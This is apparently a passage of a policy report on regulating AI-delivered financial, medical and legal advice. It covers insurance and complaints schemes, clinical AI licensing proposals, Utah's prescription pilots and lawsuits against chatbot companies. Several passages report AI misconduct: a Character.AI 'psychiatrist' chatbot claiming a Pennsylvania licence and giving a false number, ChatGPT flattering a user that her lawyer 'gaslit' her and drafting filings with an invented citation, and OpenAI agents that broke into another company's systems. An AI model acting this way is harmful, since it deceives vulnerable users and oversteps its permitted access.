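Revenue is a poor guide to the risk of a cheap automated service. If the service with 10,000 clients charges each of them A$150 a year, its revenue is A$1.5 million and its minimum cover is A$2 million. An error that cost every client A$2,000 would cause A$20 million in losses. The policy would pay each client about A$200, leaving A$18 million uninsured. A traditional firm with 375 clients paying A$4,000 each has the same revenue and the same minimum cover, but if every client lost A$2,000, the policy would cover the full A$750,000.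 ASIC tells firms to consider their own circumstances as well as its minimums, but a start-up trying to limit its costs may buy only the minimum.

Two lawyers told Money Management in September 2025 that an insurer may treat losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. That would limit the payout to the maximum for one claim. But it could also help clients who had each lost a small amount, because many policies make the firm pay the first part of each claim, known as the excess. If the excess is A$10,000 and every client's A$2,000 loss is a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing. If the losses form one claim, the firm pays the first A$10,000 and the insurer covers the rest up to the limit.

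An insurer that covers many firms using one model faces the same concentration of risk. It might raise premiums, exclude AI errors from coverage or require test results. Requiring test results would be useful because it would give small firms a financial reason to test even when no regulator was monitoring them.

### Class actions and compensation

Class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many people with similar claims, suit errors that an advice tool repeats across many clients. Few clients would pay a lawyer to recover A$2,000, but 10,000 such claims are worth pursuing together, and the court can examine the faulty rule once. The lawyers who spoke to Money Management knew of no Australian class action over a digital advice tool, but they thought one was possible because the Corporations Act lets clients recover losses caused by a breach of an adviser's duties. Each client would still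 have to show that the breach caused her a loss, which in effect means showing that she relied on the advice.

American clients have a narrower route. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that the Investment Advisers Act does not let them sue for damages, though they can ask a court to cancel the advisory contract and return their fees. For damages they normally have to rely on state law. The SEC can also put penalties into a Fair Fund, which distributes the money to harmed investors. Betterment, whose clients had lost about $4 million, paid $9 million into one. The SEC did not use a Fair Fund in Ally's case, but it made the firm send affected clients a copy of the order. Ally also agreed not to use its penalty payment as grounds for asking a court to reduce any damages.

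When failures are widespread, the FCA can order firms to find and compensate affected customers, so customers do not have to discover the error themselves.

In Australia, if a firm fails to pay compensation that AFCA has awarded, the Compensation Scheme of Last Resort may pay instead, with money raised largely from the industry. ASIC must then cancel the firm's licence. It cancelled Wealth Trail's after the scheme had paid A$150,000 on the firm's behalf (ASIC, 2025). Wealth Trail was already in liquidation, so the cancellation can have done little to deter it. If a careless firm's automated advice caused large losses and the firm could not pay, careful firms would help fund the compensation.

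### Who can use a complaints body

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority and the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service decide complaints from consumers and small businesses without charging them. A decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. Whether a customer can use either scheme depends mainly on who provided the service, and using AI does not take a licensed firm outside either scheme.

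| Source of the advice | UK Financial Ombudsman Service | AFCA |
|---|---|---|
| An authorised or licensed firm's digital adviser | Yes, against the firm | Yes, against the firm |
| A human adviser who relied on a chatbot | Yes, against the adviser's firm | Yes, against the licensed firm |
| An unlicensed general-purpose chatbot, with the purchase made through a licensed broker | Not against the chatbot company; possibly against the broker for its own mistakes | Not against the chatbot company; possibly against the broker for its own mistakes |

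The 58-year-old who sells Harbour Growth because a general assistant told her to could complain if her broker sold the wrong number of shares, but she could not hold the broker responsible for the recommendation. ASIC warns on its consumer website, Moneysmart, that AI platforms are generally not licensed to give personal financial advice. This gap matters more as these services gain access to more personal data. When asked about ChatGPT's new feature for linking bank accounts, ASIC gave a reply that the trade publication ifa described as relatively non-committal.

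Even if Fatchett is right that some chatbot answers are regulated advice in Britain, a user could not automatically take a complaint to the ombudsman, because its compulsory powers cover authorised firms. She would have to go to court. If the chatbot company had broken the law by advising without authorisation, she could try to recover her subscription, but that would be far less than a loss on her pension.

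Under British law, a contract with an authorised firm may be unenforceable if the customer entered it because of something an unauthorised adviser said or did. In 2021 the Court of Appeal used this rule to let a lorry driver undo his pension contract after an unauthorised introducer had advised him. In principle, a customer who bought a fund on a chatbot's advice could try the same argument against the company that sold it. She would first have to show, contrary to the FCA's current position, that the chatbot was carrying on a regulated activity. The court could still enforce the contract if that was fair, and a seller that didn't know she had consulted a chatbot would have a strong case.

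A government could give chatbot users a complaints body without requiring a full advice licence. Australia's scams prevention framework already obliges global digital platforms to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) scheme, though only for complaints about scams, as State of Digital Publishing reports. If that obligation were extended to financial advice from chatbots, AFCA would also need a standard for judging the answers. It can ask whether a licensed adviser acted in the client's best interests, but Parliament would have to decide whether a general-purpose assistant owes its users the same duty or a weaker one.

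## Medicine: proposals to license the AI system itself

Several researchers in American medicine think an AI system that treats patients should hold its own licence, as a doctor does. The licence would define the system's scope of practice, and a board could narrow that scope or withdraw the licence. In finance, by contrast, when software gives bad advice, the regulator tries to hold responsible the company behind it and the manager who should have prevented the error.

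### Why device approval fits poorly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much clinical software as a medical device. A manufacturer states what its product is for and submits evidence, often that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA clears it for that use. Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, report that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks.

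They gave three reasons why the FDA's process does not suit generative AI. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarises them. The FDA reviews a fixed algorithm once, but developers keep updating their models. It clears a product for a stated use, but nobody can list in advance every use of a model that reads scans, doses drugs and counsels patients. It also expects to deal with one manufacturer, but a hospital's assistant may combine one company's open-weight model with another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-in.

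A licence deals best with the second problem, because a doctor's licence has always covered thousands of tasks that nobody wrote down. The other two problems remain, because a licensing board would still have to decide when an update creates a new system and which of the three companies is responsible for it.

In practice, the alternative to a licence is often no approval at all. Bressman wrote in April 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any generative AI model. The law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, and he said that companies work hard to avoid having their products classed as medical devices.

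### A licence modelled on the physician assistant's

Bressman and his co-authors looked to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision and need more of it for some tasks than for others. Suppose a company wants its model to read chest scans and adjust blood pressure drugs. Under the scheme, which Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out part by part, it would go through these steps:

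1. The company applies for a core licence for the base model and names the competencies it wants the licence to cover.
2. The model takes technical tests of each competency, the equivalent of national board exams, and must reach a minimum standard.
3. The model enters a "residency", a supervised pilot in a health system accredited for the purpose.
4. The licensing authority sets the scope of practice: which functions, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. The model might need a radiologist to confirm every scan but be free to adjust blood pressure drugs within set limits.
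5. Each hospital decides which licensed functions to allow on its own wards, much as it decides which operations a surgeon may perform there. It monitors the results and can switch the model off.
6. Every year the company reruns an updated set of tests and reports on clinical performance.
7. A board handles complaints. It can put the model on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it publishes a database of disciplined models.

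Under the proposal, a new federal board would ideally oversee all this, but existing bodies could share the work instead. The FDA would still assess models before release, which would spare companies 50 separate state applications. Selected health systems would run the residencies, and state medical boards would handle continuing oversight and discipline. A federal body would harmonise the state boards' standards.

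The residency is the most valuable part because it tests the system with real patients and staff, and exam questions and simulated patients cannot replace that. State discipline looks like the weakest part because a faulty model makes the same mistakes in every state at once. The federal body would need the power to extend an urgent suspension to every state, which goes beyond harmonising standards.

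### The editorial's objections

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal "a clever thought experiment" in the journal's accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed that licensing would be more flexible than current regulation, and noted that generative models, like people, make mistakes from missing knowledge or lapses of judgement. They thought the existing rules were adequate for many single-purpose tools.

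They also listed unresolved details in the proposal. Someone has to evaluate a model's potential for harm before patients encounter it, so they expected some central regulation to continue. The proposal already leaves that job to the FDA. A licence would therefore come on top of a federal review, and the FDA would still have to work out how to review a general-purpose model, which is the difficulty the proposal was meant to avoid.

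The editorial called liability "a thorny question". The proposal makes the supervising clinician and the institution liable when a model has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function, and the developer liable when the model works with more autonomy on lower-risk functions. Dattani reports that the authors expect this clarity to help a market in AI insurance develop.

The logic is that whoever can stop an error should pay for it, which works if the supervisor can stop it. Suppose an oncologist must approve 200 doses a day and misses a wrong one. She and her hospital would have to compensate the patient, although only the developer could have noticed the same error appearing in 30 hospitals. The rule also gives developers a reason to keep a nominal supervisor in place for risky work. Splitting the compensation between the developer and the hospital would give both a reason to look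 for mistakes.

The editorial's last doubt was whether anyone could build a body with as much expertise in judging AI as medical boards have in judging doctors. Supporters of licensing have since moved towards a national solution, which largely concedes the point about state boards. Bressman argued in April that a central authority should oversee the process, with common standards and tests for risks specific to AI, such as sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user).

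Experts interviewed by Medscape (2026) were less sure that any single scheme would be enough. One, McCoy, described a "fragile frontier", meaning that a model can do extremely well on one test and fail badly on another. He expected safeguards to accumulate piecemeal, some through malpractice suits. If he is right that performance is this uneven, a board could not safely infer one competency from another and would have to test each function on the licence separately. That would make a broad licence expensive, although breadth was the main attraction of licensing.

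### The 2026 framework for AI that works alone

In April 2026 a second group went further. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) covers agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. It starts from the shortage of doctors. Alon Bergman argued in an interview with Penn LDI that AI can help existing clinicians do more, but only up to a limit and at the risk of burning them out. He thinks only systems that handle part of the work with little or no supervision add real capacity.

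Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. Before an AI system could provide primary care there, it would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with clinicians reviewing its cases. It would get a licence only after it had performed adequately on a set number of patients, and the licence would cover a defined scope in that setting. For example, the system might take histories and recommend next steps but leave prescribing to a clinician. The licence would last a year or two and would depend on continued monitoring.

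The exam requirement is stricter for AI than for people. By definition, no more than about half of human candidates can reach the median on all three steps, and the rest can still become doctors if they pass. Step 1 has also been pass/fail since 2022, so the examiners would have to supply a median for scores they no longer report to candidates. Even so, the requirement is easy for AI to meet, and leading models met it some time ago. Less than two weeks before the framework appeared, Bressman had written that passing a board-style exam "is no longer a meaningful benchmark". The exam is still an easy way to exclude a poor model, but nearly all the screening would have to happen during the supervised period.

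That period is awkward in the setting Bergman chose, a clinic without physicians, because doctors elsewhere would have to review the cases remotely. If the first licence excludes prescribing, the clinic would also still need a clinician for every patient who needs a drug. The early gain in capacity would therefore be smaller than the argument from the shortage implies.

Licensing by setting is still an improvement on licensing a base model. Bergman argued that a vendor's good results may not hold for another hospital's patients, citing the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool meant to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital. Bergman therefore wants every institution to validate a system on its own patients and to plan how it will pass on difficult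 cases, report harm and eventually retire the system.

Bergman and his co-authors want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by fees from developers. The office would certify competence nationwide, using benchmarks developed with specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residencies. Bergman advised states to concentrate on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage rather than certify competence themselves.

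The medical profession's own bodies have not accepted that AI should practise autonomously. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should only support clinical decisions, which leaves nothing for an autonomous licence to permit. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA article that the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures reposted, argues instead that AI alone may become better than a doctor with AI at the thinking parts of medicine. It also reports that Robert Wachter, one of the framework's three authors, expects AI-only care to be medicine's "economy class". A licence that exists mainly for clinics without doctors could have that effect by making a lower standard of care official in poor areas, or it could bring adequate care to patients who now have no care at all. The outcome depends on how demanding the supervised period is.

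### Two model bills with one text

Some advocates have taken their proposals directly to the states. The Cicero Institute, a Texas policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, drafts bills for state legislatures to adopt. The August version of its *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) is nearly identical to the *Clinical AI Services Act* from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. Both texts have the same rules on who holds the licence, who sits on the board and who pays for harm. ALEC posted its version as a draft, which becomes official ALEC policy only if the legislators on ALEC's board approve it.

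The licence holder is a company, although Cicero promotes the bill as treating AI as a provider of care. The bill calls the holder an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider" and defines it as a corporate or legal entity. The licence is closer to ASIC's licence for a robo-advice firm than to Bressman's licence for a model. For supervised or autonomous services, the company must appoint a medical director, a doctor licensed in the state who oversees safety and quality. Holding that post does not by itself make the doctor liable for what the AI does.

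AI that only provides information would not need a licence. Neither would AI that advises on preventive care or on chronic or non-critical conditions, even if it advises the patient directly. An assistant could therefore suggest changes to a patient's diabetes treatment without a licence, as long as it left the decision to the patient.

A nine-member board advises the state official who grants licences and imposes discipline. The governor appoints the members and can remove them at any time. Four are licensed health professionals, four are experts in fields such as AI, health technology or patient safety, and one represents the public. The board usually only makes recommendations, but six of its members must approve any general rule that would materially narrow what licensed AI may do or create a significant new barrier to entry. Such a rule also requires written findings that it is the least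 restrictive way to deal with a proven risk.

Any four members can therefore block a new restriction. The four experts, who might all come from technology companies, could block one that every health professional and the public member supported. The professionals have the same veto, but it is of little use to them because relaxing a rule does not require six votes. Cicero defends the supermajority as a guard against "professional turf wars", and Friedman's complaint that licensing boards protect incumbents gives this argument some support. But the bill guards only against capture by doctors, and the companies it licenses would have at least as much to gain from capturing the board.

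The deadlines also favour applicants. If the official has not decided within 90 days of a complete application, or 120 days if the application needs an ethics review, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days. The company only has to swear that it meets the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. An understaffed agency would therefore license systems before it had finished examining them.

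A patient who reasonably relies on a licensed service has the same kind of relationship with the company as with a doctor, and can sue it for harm. The company must hold a bond of at least $50,000 and malpractice insurance, for which the bill suggests limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. During the provisional period, which normally lasts at least two years, states would cap damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent or worse. They would not cap damages for lost earnings and medical costs. The cap would affect children and retired people most, because they have few earnings to claim. The suggested insurance would also run out quickly if one fault harmed many patients, since $3 million shared among 10,000 patients is $300 each. But the bill does tell companies to take their number of patients into account.

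The rules on records have a more serious gap. A company must keep a snapshot of every version of its algorithm for two years, but not of components it cannot access, such as another company's large language model. In many services, that model would produce the advice. The company's insurance must last a year longer than the state's deadline for malpractice suits. If that deadline is two years or more, a patient could bring an insured claim after the company had lawfully deleted the snapshot needed to investigate it.

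| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero and ALEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the licence covers | A base model, with named functions | An AI system in one setting | A company's clinical service |
| Entry test | Tests of each competency | Human median on all three exam steps | Benchmarks based on a prudent human clinician |
| Supervised practice | Required, in an accredited health system | Required, in the clinic itself | A provisional period, in which the state may require doctors to review cases |
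| Main authority | A federal board, or the FDA and state boards | A new federal office | A state official |

Cicero's bill is meant to avoid FDA regulation by defining autonomous clinical AI as a professional service, which states regulate, rather than a commercial device. A state's definition cannot determine whether the FDA has authority, and by its own terms the bill does not authorise anything federal law expressly forbids.

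### The Healthy Technology Act

Congress could resolve the conflict between state and federal authority. The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, a bill by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the technology. According to *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025), from Schweikert's office, the bill doesn't specify which drugs AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a doctor would have to review the prescription.

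Schweikert introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. That referral was still the latest action in August 2026. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors in April 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and would then have to be reintroduced. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced their own bills to license AI medical services.

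### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The pilot uses the state's existing regulatory sandbox, a programme in which officials can suspend particular rules for an approved company for one to three years. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot's central term, which is that the state will not enforce against Doctronic the unprofessional-conduct laws that bind doctors, as long as the company keeps to its contract. Doctronic therefore has no licence in the ordinary sense, and it negotiated its obligations under the contract itself.

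The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about medical history. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refer the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. The list of permitted drugs had 192 entries at first and 191 by August. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment.

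Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, during which doctors reviewed every request. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate. When the AI declined to renew for clinical reasons, doctors agreed in 69% of cases and thought it was too cautious in the rest.

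At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would endorse about 22. In the second phase, Doctronic will check only 10% of cases, so at the same rate its doctors would see about two of those 22. A renewal that neither doctor endorses may still be harmless. The state reported that the disagreements it had seen ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk, and after about three months it knew of no serious safety incident.

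The evidence is still thin. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. The state's early update had no robust evidence of benefit because the state planned to measure most outcomes later. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might fix the excess caution, but the results would then describe an earlier version of the system.

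Utah set a clearer standard for its second pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 cases, which they review before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. The first threshold allows at most four disagreements, and a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing, so even this short test screens out mediocre systems fairly well. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have fallen short of the first threshold, if Utah had counted agreement in the same way for both companies.

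The strongest protest came from Utah's medical licensing board, whose members learned of the pilot from news reports after it had started. In a letter to the state, the board warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years, and it asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied that it had thoroughly vetted the company's safety plan and kept the pilot running. It later set up a joint working group with the board. ABC News reported in July that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the pilot.

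The board has an obvious stake in who may prescribe, but its complaint about expertise is hard to dismiss. In Utah, people who understood AI approved a medical service without consulting anyone whose job is to judge medical practice. The editorial had raised the opposite concern, that medical boards might not understand AI.

Federal law is also a problem. Bressman argued that Doctronic's software meets the FDA's own definition of a device. Utah and the company maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states control. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilot continue but doesn't establish that it is lawful. It is unclear who would pay an injured patient. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of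 law and health policy, said in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked out liability, mostly because no one has brought the question before them.

Mello also warned of scope creep, in which approval of one modest use soon leads to much wider ones. By October Utah had four pilots, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). One pilot, run by Nolla Health, writes new prescriptions for acne under a doctor's oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Acne is a cautious place to start, but the state had presented the Doctronic pilot as safe partly because the AI would not issue new prescriptions, and nine months later it approved an AI that does.

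### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Unlike Utah, which suspended its medical practice rules for one company, Pennsylvania enforced its own. On 1 May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create and talk to fictional characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), one of its investigators opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry.

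He told the chatbot, Emilie, that he felt sad, empty and tired. It mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and said that judging whether medication could help was within its remit "as a Doctor". When asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The state relies on its decades-old Medical Practice Act, which forbids practising medicine, or offering to, without a licence. It is seeking an injunction, which does not require proof that any patient was harmed. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* noted in May that no court had yet ruled on the allegations.

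The Associated Press's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) raises the question of whether AI can practise medicine or only repeat material from the internet. The state avoids part of this question by accusing the company rather than the chatbot. Character Technologies can argue that a user wrote the character and that the service is for fiction, but a false licence number is hard to explain as entertainment, since a person in distress might well believe it. In June, White's *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (2026) reported that chatbots on five other sites had also given a journalist false Pennsylvania licence numbers.

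The case is mainly about the use of a false title, which a state could prohibit through certification alone. Two private suits against OpenAI test the harder claim that the advice itself is the practice of medicine. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports on one, which concerns advice on mental health treatment. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the other, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive. If a court accepts that this was unlicensed practice, a company could not protect itself just by training its chatbot never to call itself a doctor.

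## Law: authorised AI firms and the ban on unauthorised practice

Legal systems differ on whether giving unlicensed legal advice is itself an offence. A company can sell legal advice from a chatbot in London without a licence from any legal regulator, but might break the law by selling the same advice in New York.

### Two ways to reserve legal work

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities in England and Wales: appearing in court for someone, conducting litigation, preparing certain property and court documents, preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. Anyone who does one of these without authorisation or an exemption risks two years in prison. General legal advice isn't reserved, so anyone may give it, paid or unpaid, although a few fields such as immigration have their own rules. A separate law protects the title of solicitor, so for ordinary advice the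 system is something close to certification.

American states ban the unauthorised practice of law, and many define practice broadly enough to include advice. In *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (2026), the federal judge Lewis Kaplan explained that the practice of law in New York includes legal advice "directed to particular clients", but not publications that set out the law for any interested reader.

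| Task | England and Wales | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a guide to defending a debt claim | Anyone | Anyone |
| Tell a particular person which defences to raise | Anyone | Licensed lawyers, with limited exceptions |
| Start a court claim on a client's behalf | Authorised people and firms | Licensed lawyers |
| Use the title of solicitor or attorney | Qualified people only | Qualified people only |

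Under the English approach, someone who loses money on a chatbot's advice generally cannot use the Legal Ombudsman, because it handles complaints about authorised lawyers and firms. In 2020 an independent review by the legal academic Stephen Mayson recommended a register of everyone who provides legal services, including through technology, but the government has not created one.

### Garfield.Law

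In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law, founded by commercial litigator Philip Young and quantum physicist Daniel Long. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the firm began by helping businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, the limit for most small claims. The system guides them through the process as far as trial. Starting a claim on a client's behalf is a reserved activity, unlike writing to a debtor.

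The first AI law firm approved by the SRA charges from £2, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm In Bid To Broaden Access To Justice*. The low price matters because a business chasing £400 could easily spend more than that on a solicitor, and the winner of a small claim usually cannot recover legal fees from the loser.

Before authorising the firm, the SRA sought reassurance about how the firm would check the quality of its work, keep clients' information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and it cannot propose case law, because language models tend to invent it. The firm also planned to oversee claims more closely during the launch period, and it must hold the minimum insurance that the SRA requires of every law firm.

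The restriction on case law soon looked prudent. In June 2025 the High Court dealt with a claim in which lawyers had relied on 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The restriction hardly limits Garfield in disputes over unpaid invoices, which seldom depend on precedent. It would limit Garfield more in claims over housing disrepair, which Legal Futures named as a possible next step, because courts often look to earlier awards when they set compensation.

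The SRA has since authorised at least one more AI-based firm, LawFairy, which the International Bar Association's *Future of law* discusses alongside Garfield.

### What the SRA licensed

The SRA licensed a company, Garfield.Law Ltd. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong. The AI itself has no licence and has sat no exam. If the SRA withdrew the firm's authorisation, another firm could keep using the same underlying model.

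The SRA examined Garfield's system more closely than a regulator would examine an ordinary firm's word processor. It considered what the software could and could not do and who would approve its actions. Bressman and his colleagues would write similar limits into a medical AI's scope of practice. Garfield's limits are part of a service for which solicitors are accountable, so the SRA has someone to discipline, but it has no separate test for the next version of the model.

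The client's approval is a weak check on quality. A café owner can confirm that she wants to sue a customer for £900, but she hired Garfield because she doesn't know what a good claim looks like. Her approval prevents the system from suing people without her permission, but the solicitors have to catch badly drafted claims. Their supervision will matter more than her approval once the launch period is over.

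### American bans and software

Some American states once restricted legal work less than they do now. Kalish (2026) notes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that an 1842 law let any New Hampshire citizen over 21 practise, and that Indiana's 1851 constitution let every voter do so. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its Supreme Court refused a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, reasoning that the rule protected litigants from unskilful "pretenders". As companies began to compete with lawyers for paperwork, a 1917 Illinois law prohibited corporations from providing legal services to customers.

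Courts have applied bans on unauthorised practice to software for decades. In 2007 a federal appeals court held that the seller of a website for preparing bankruptcy papers had practised law without a licence. The program selected where to put a debtor's information and which property the debtor could claim to keep, as a lawyer would, instead of only copying answers into boxes.

Texas took the opposite course. In January 1999 a federal judge ruled that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that asked questions and filled in wills, leases and similar forms, was practising law. Within months, the Texas legislature exempted books, forms, computer software and similar products that clearly state they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. An appeals court then set the ruling aside. The exemption does not exclude software that adapts its output to the user, so a chatbot company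 with the right notice could reasonably argue that it is covered. The notice does not improve the advice, however. North Carolina's 2016 exemption for websites that generate legal documents is stricter, requiring a local lawyer to review the templates and barring the provider from disclaiming liability.

Utah has tested a different approach. In 2020 its Supreme Court created a sandbox for legal services, separate from the one the state uses for AI prescriptions. Companies owned by non-lawyers can apply to take part, as can services provided by software or by people without a law licence. Participants must report data that the regulator can use to look for harm to customers. This approach relies more on what happens to clients than on the provider's credentials. That suits software, but only if customers can recognise bad legal advice or someone checks a sample of the advice for them.

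The best-known federal action against a legal AI service was about how the company described its software, like most of the SEC's cases against robo-advisers, and did not use licensing law. DoNotPay had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to assess the quality of its legal features. Under an order that the FTC finalised in early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000, had to notify past subscribers and may not claim to match a human professional without evidence. A Chicago law firm had sued the company for unauthorised practice, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because the firm could not show that DoNotPay had harmed it.

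### Nippon Life v OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, alleging that it practised law without a licence when ChatGPT, its general-purpose chatbot, drafted court papers. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon in January 2024. As Kalish recounts the allegations, she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it, and he reminded her that she had signed away that right. She uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed him and used ChatGPT to challenge the settlement. When the court denied her motion, she used ChatGPT to bring another lawsuit, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. Nippon counts more than 60 filings, one of which contains an invented citation.

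Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law. It is seeking $300,000 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). The case was still pending in October.

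OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon alleges. Nippon answers that it is suing OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its tool. It has also cited OpenAI's account of AI agents that broke into another company's systems, in which OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is being inconsistent when it praises ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers but describes it as a word predictor. The two positions are compatible, since a legal textbook helps people without intending anything. The argument about intent is mainly a defence to the claims of interference and abuse of process. On the licensing claim, the harder question is whether OpenAI gave Dela Torre legal advice or sold her a tool for representing herself, which she was entitled to do.

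Kalish compares ChatGPT to an unlicensed friend, who would clearly have broken Illinois law by giving the same help. OpenAI would prefer a comparison with the publisher of a self-help book, who would not have broken the law. ChatGPT resembles the friend in that it wrote its replies for one person, about her own dispute and from her own documents. Nippon has made its case harder to win by relying on a statute that Illinois wrote for unlicensed individuals. Kalish considers the 1917 law on corporations the obvious fit, but Nippon did not plead it, so a victory for OpenAI might leave that law untested.

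Nippon is also an unusual plaintiff, because bans on unauthorised practice exist mainly to protect clients and Nippon was the client's opponent. Its legal bills are a cost to a third party, the kind of harm that even Friedman thought might justify licensing. Courts can already sanction people who file meritless papers, but those sanctions would fall on Dela Torre and give OpenAI no reason to change anything. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the product's design was at fault and that better accuracy would not have fixed it. A product liability claim would avoid the question of whether software can practise law, though American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in such claims.

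### State bills on chatbot professionals

State legislators have begun to write rules for chatbots instead of waiting for courts to extend existing ones. Some rules reserve the work for licensed professionals, as in Illinois, which has prohibited AI from providing therapy since August 2025 but lets licensed therapists use it for support tasks. Others protect professional titles, such as a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars AI systems from implying that they hold a healthcare licence.

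New York's S7263 changed from the broader kind of bill to the narrower kind. The original Assembly text, on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025) page, prohibited a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. A later version added law to the professions it covered. Customers could sue for damages, and telling them they were talking to a machine was no defence.

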